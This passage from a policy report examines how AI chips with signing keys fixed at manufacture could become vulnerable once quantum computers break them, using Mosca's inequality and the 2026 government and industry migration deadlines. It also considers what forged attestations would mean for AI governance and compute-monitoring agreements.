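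Archives are an exception. Inspectors might keep signed records of training runs and consult them years later, by which time a data centre's operator could forge replacements with old dates. To prevent this, inspectors could take a fingerprint of each record now, then date and sign it with a post-quantum scheme. This would be easy because it requires no change to the chips.

The difference between secrets and signatures is a good reason to upgrade key exchange first, and the industry is doing so. According to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026), products with post-quantum key exchange are already shipping, while signatures lag behind. But a delay in upgrading signatures is more serious for chips than for websites, because a chip sold with an old signature scheme may have to keep it for life.

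### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. There is a problem if

$$X + Y > Z$$

where X is the number of years that secrets or devices must stay trustworthy, Y is the number of years the migration takes, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the cryptography.

Suppose an AI chip with keys fixed at manufacture stays in service for five years, and its maker needs three years to design and release a post-quantum replacement. The last chip of the old design then goes on sale in three years and retires in eight. The table shows what happens if today's encryption is broken in eight, six or four years. All these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

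| Years until the break (Z) | Exposure of the last old chip | Old chips in use at the break, steady sales | Old chips in use at the break, sales doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 2 years | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 4 years | 80% | 48% |

The old chips would go out of service just in time if today's encryption were broken in eight years, and any delay in retiring them would leave some exposed. If the break came in four years, even a chip bought today would be exposed for its last year.

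If sales grow quickly, old chips become a smaller share of those in use, but this helps less than it seems because a forger can pretend to have an old chip as long as verifiers accept the old signatures from any chip. The danger ends only when verifiers stop accepting those signatures, which also means rejecting every genuine chip that can't produce a better one.

Some keys are meant to last much longer than five years. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* includes a P-384 certificate, valid from 2025 to the end of 2039, for signing the approved measurements of a network card. NVIDIA could replace the key sooner because it isn't fused into the card.

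The forecasts discussed earlier leave all three dates in the table possible.

### How the deadlines moved in 2026

Governments and companies brought several migration deadlines forward in 2026. Google set a 2029 target for its own systems. In June, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set dates for the US government's most important systems. The 2035 date that press reports often attribute to the order comes from a budget office memo issued two days later, Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

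| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Most important US federal systems, key exchange | end of 2030 |
| Federal contractors, under a rule still to be written | end of 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems, signatures | end of 2031 |
| Remaining US federal systems | 2035 |

The memo warns that a code-breaking quantum computer could be used to impersonate devices, and says attestation must move to post-quantum algorithms "to prevent device spoofing". Agencies must also identify systems that can't support the new algorithms and prioritize replacing or retiring those systems.

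The signature deadline will soon affect what agencies buy. If an agency installs a chip of the old design in an important system after 2026 and plans to use it for five years, the agency will have to retire the chip early to meet the deadline.

National security systems follow separate rules. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that new purchases must be quantum-resistant from 2027 and all such systems must be quantum-resistant by 2035. The NSA called for faster migration in December, a month before the purchasing rule was due to take effect. The agency warned that firmware signatures and the hardware that checks them may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so buying the wrong equipment now could "require costly hardware replacement".

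In the joint statement setting their 2027 deadline, Anthropic and OpenAI promise to move critical systems sooner, but they don't mention the chips they use. They can update their servers and software by the deadline, but they can't change keys that NVIDIA has already fused into GPUs.

None of these deadlines applies to a private AI data centre with no government contracts. Government purchasing could still help, because a chipmaker that has to build a post-quantum version of a chip for military customers may sell the same design to everyone.

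### What AI can do for defenders

AI can also speed up the migration, starting with the search for vulnerable cryptography. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA's list of urgent steps begins with an inventory, which suggests that many organizations don't know what cryptography they use. Vought's memo calls manual methods "often insufficient" and recommends tools that scan code and network traffic. These tools don't have to use AI, but a language model could probably find cryptography that ordinary scanners miss, such as an encryption routine a programmer wrote from scratch years ago.

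AI can then help rewrite the code. Coding agents that can shrink a quantum attack circuit can also replace calls to an old cryptographic library, which is more routine and easy to test. Vought recommends setting the algorithm in a settings file instead of in the program, so that the next change of algorithm won't require new code.

Rewriting software in a hurry introduces bugs, which AI can also help catch. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such work used to take experts years; verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Such a proof can show that a program never crashes with a certain type of memory error, but not that the mathematics behind an encryption scheme is secure.

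These advances help software more than chips. In Mosca's inequality, AI mainly reduces Y, the time needed for migration. A software update also ends reliance on the old signatures, so X almost disappears, but with a key fused into a chip, X stays at five years. Suppose AI can do half of the three-year chip redesign twice as fast, while manufacturing and testing take as long as before. The redesign then takes two and a quarter years, and if the break comes in six years, the exposure falls from two years to one and a quarter. If the break came in four years, even an instant redesign would leave chips sold today exposed for a year.

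### What chipmakers can still fix

Some existing chips might be partly fixable. A firmware update could have a chip create a post-quantum key and sign a certificate for it with its old key. This would have to happen before quantum computers can forge the old key's signatures. But the chip also has permanent code that checks the first firmware it loads. If that check relies on elliptic curves, an attacker could later forge firmware that misuses the new key. On some GPUs, a separate security chip also checks the firmware. A better version of that chip might help, though an owner with physical access could try to bypass it.

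New chips can avoid the problem. Conference slides by Stern (2026) list the algorithms the NSA approves for national security systems. For firmware, the list includes LMS and XMSS, which depend only on hash functions, the tools that produce digital fingerprints. Neither Shor's algorithm nor the recent lattice attack applies to them. Each LMS or XMSS key can sign only a limited number of times, which is enough for a manufacturer that releases a few updates a year but not for a chip that signs reports all day. For general signatures, the slides list ML-DSA, the lattice standard.

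At the security level the NSA requires, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes and a public key 2,592, compared with about 96 bytes each for P-384. The keys and signatures in the H100's chain of five certificates would grow from about 1 kilobyte to about 36 kilobytes. The increase is trivial for a server but can be a problem for a small security processor, which is one reason the NSA tells buyers to check that equipment has enough memory and processing power.

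The lattice result is a reason not to make ML-DSA permanent either. CIRG recommends systems whose cryptographic schemes can be replaced quickly. A chip could have a permanent hash-based check for firmware and keep the attestation algorithm in firmware that the manufacturer can update.

Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) describes a new definition of a post-quantum-ready TPM, which customers can use to check a vendor's claim before they buy. A TPM is a common security chip that also signs part of the GB200 switch tray's attestation.

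### Does faster code-breaking leave less time for AI governance?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly that AI is shortening the time left to secure the systems that govern it. The companies' December statement is about the internet, and the NSA's is about classified and military systems. Chris Hickman, chief security officer at Keyfactor, comes closest in Lynn (2026), *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*. He thinks AI may have brought the threat to widely used cryptography closer, but he sees no specific evidence of a new timeline and isn't discussing AI governance. The claim is therefore an inference that depends on several assumptions.

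For now, AI governance mostly doesn't rely on chip signatures. Export controls depend on licences, customs checks and sales records, and AI companies' safety policies depend on their staff and outside evaluators. Forged attestations would endanger encrypted model weights first, but they would do far more damage if countries later signed an agreement that relied on chips to report their own use.

The inference also assumes that AI will bring the break forward while vulnerable chips are still in use. The qubit savings measured so far suggest that AI has brought a quantum attack forward by a few months to a few years. In the six-year example, a break one year earlier would raise the last chip's exposure from two years to three. Chipmakers could offset the extra year by finishing the redesign a year sooner.

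A mathematical attack is harder to plan for because nobody can estimate Z. If the unpublished weaknesses affect P-384 and someone turns them into a practical attack, there may be no time left to replace the chips. The public evidence doesn't show whether either is likely.

The cheater must also have access to the attack. The first code-breaking quantum computers will probably belong to governments and a few large companies. This reduces the risk from ordinary thieves but is a problem for international agreements, because inspectors would need to check those same organizations. Mathematical attacks raise a similar problem, because the two companies known to hold unpublished findings are also leading AI developers, whose training runs a monitoring scheme would cover. They reported the findings to the US government, but another developer or country might not.

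Inspectors may also have evidence that doesn't depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. They can count chips, put seals on equipment, measure a data centre's electricity use and interview its staff. A large training run would be hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. But these methods are slower and more intrusive than reading a signed report, and countries may refuse to allow them. An agreement that relied on attestation to avoid such inspections would be the most exposed to forged signatures.
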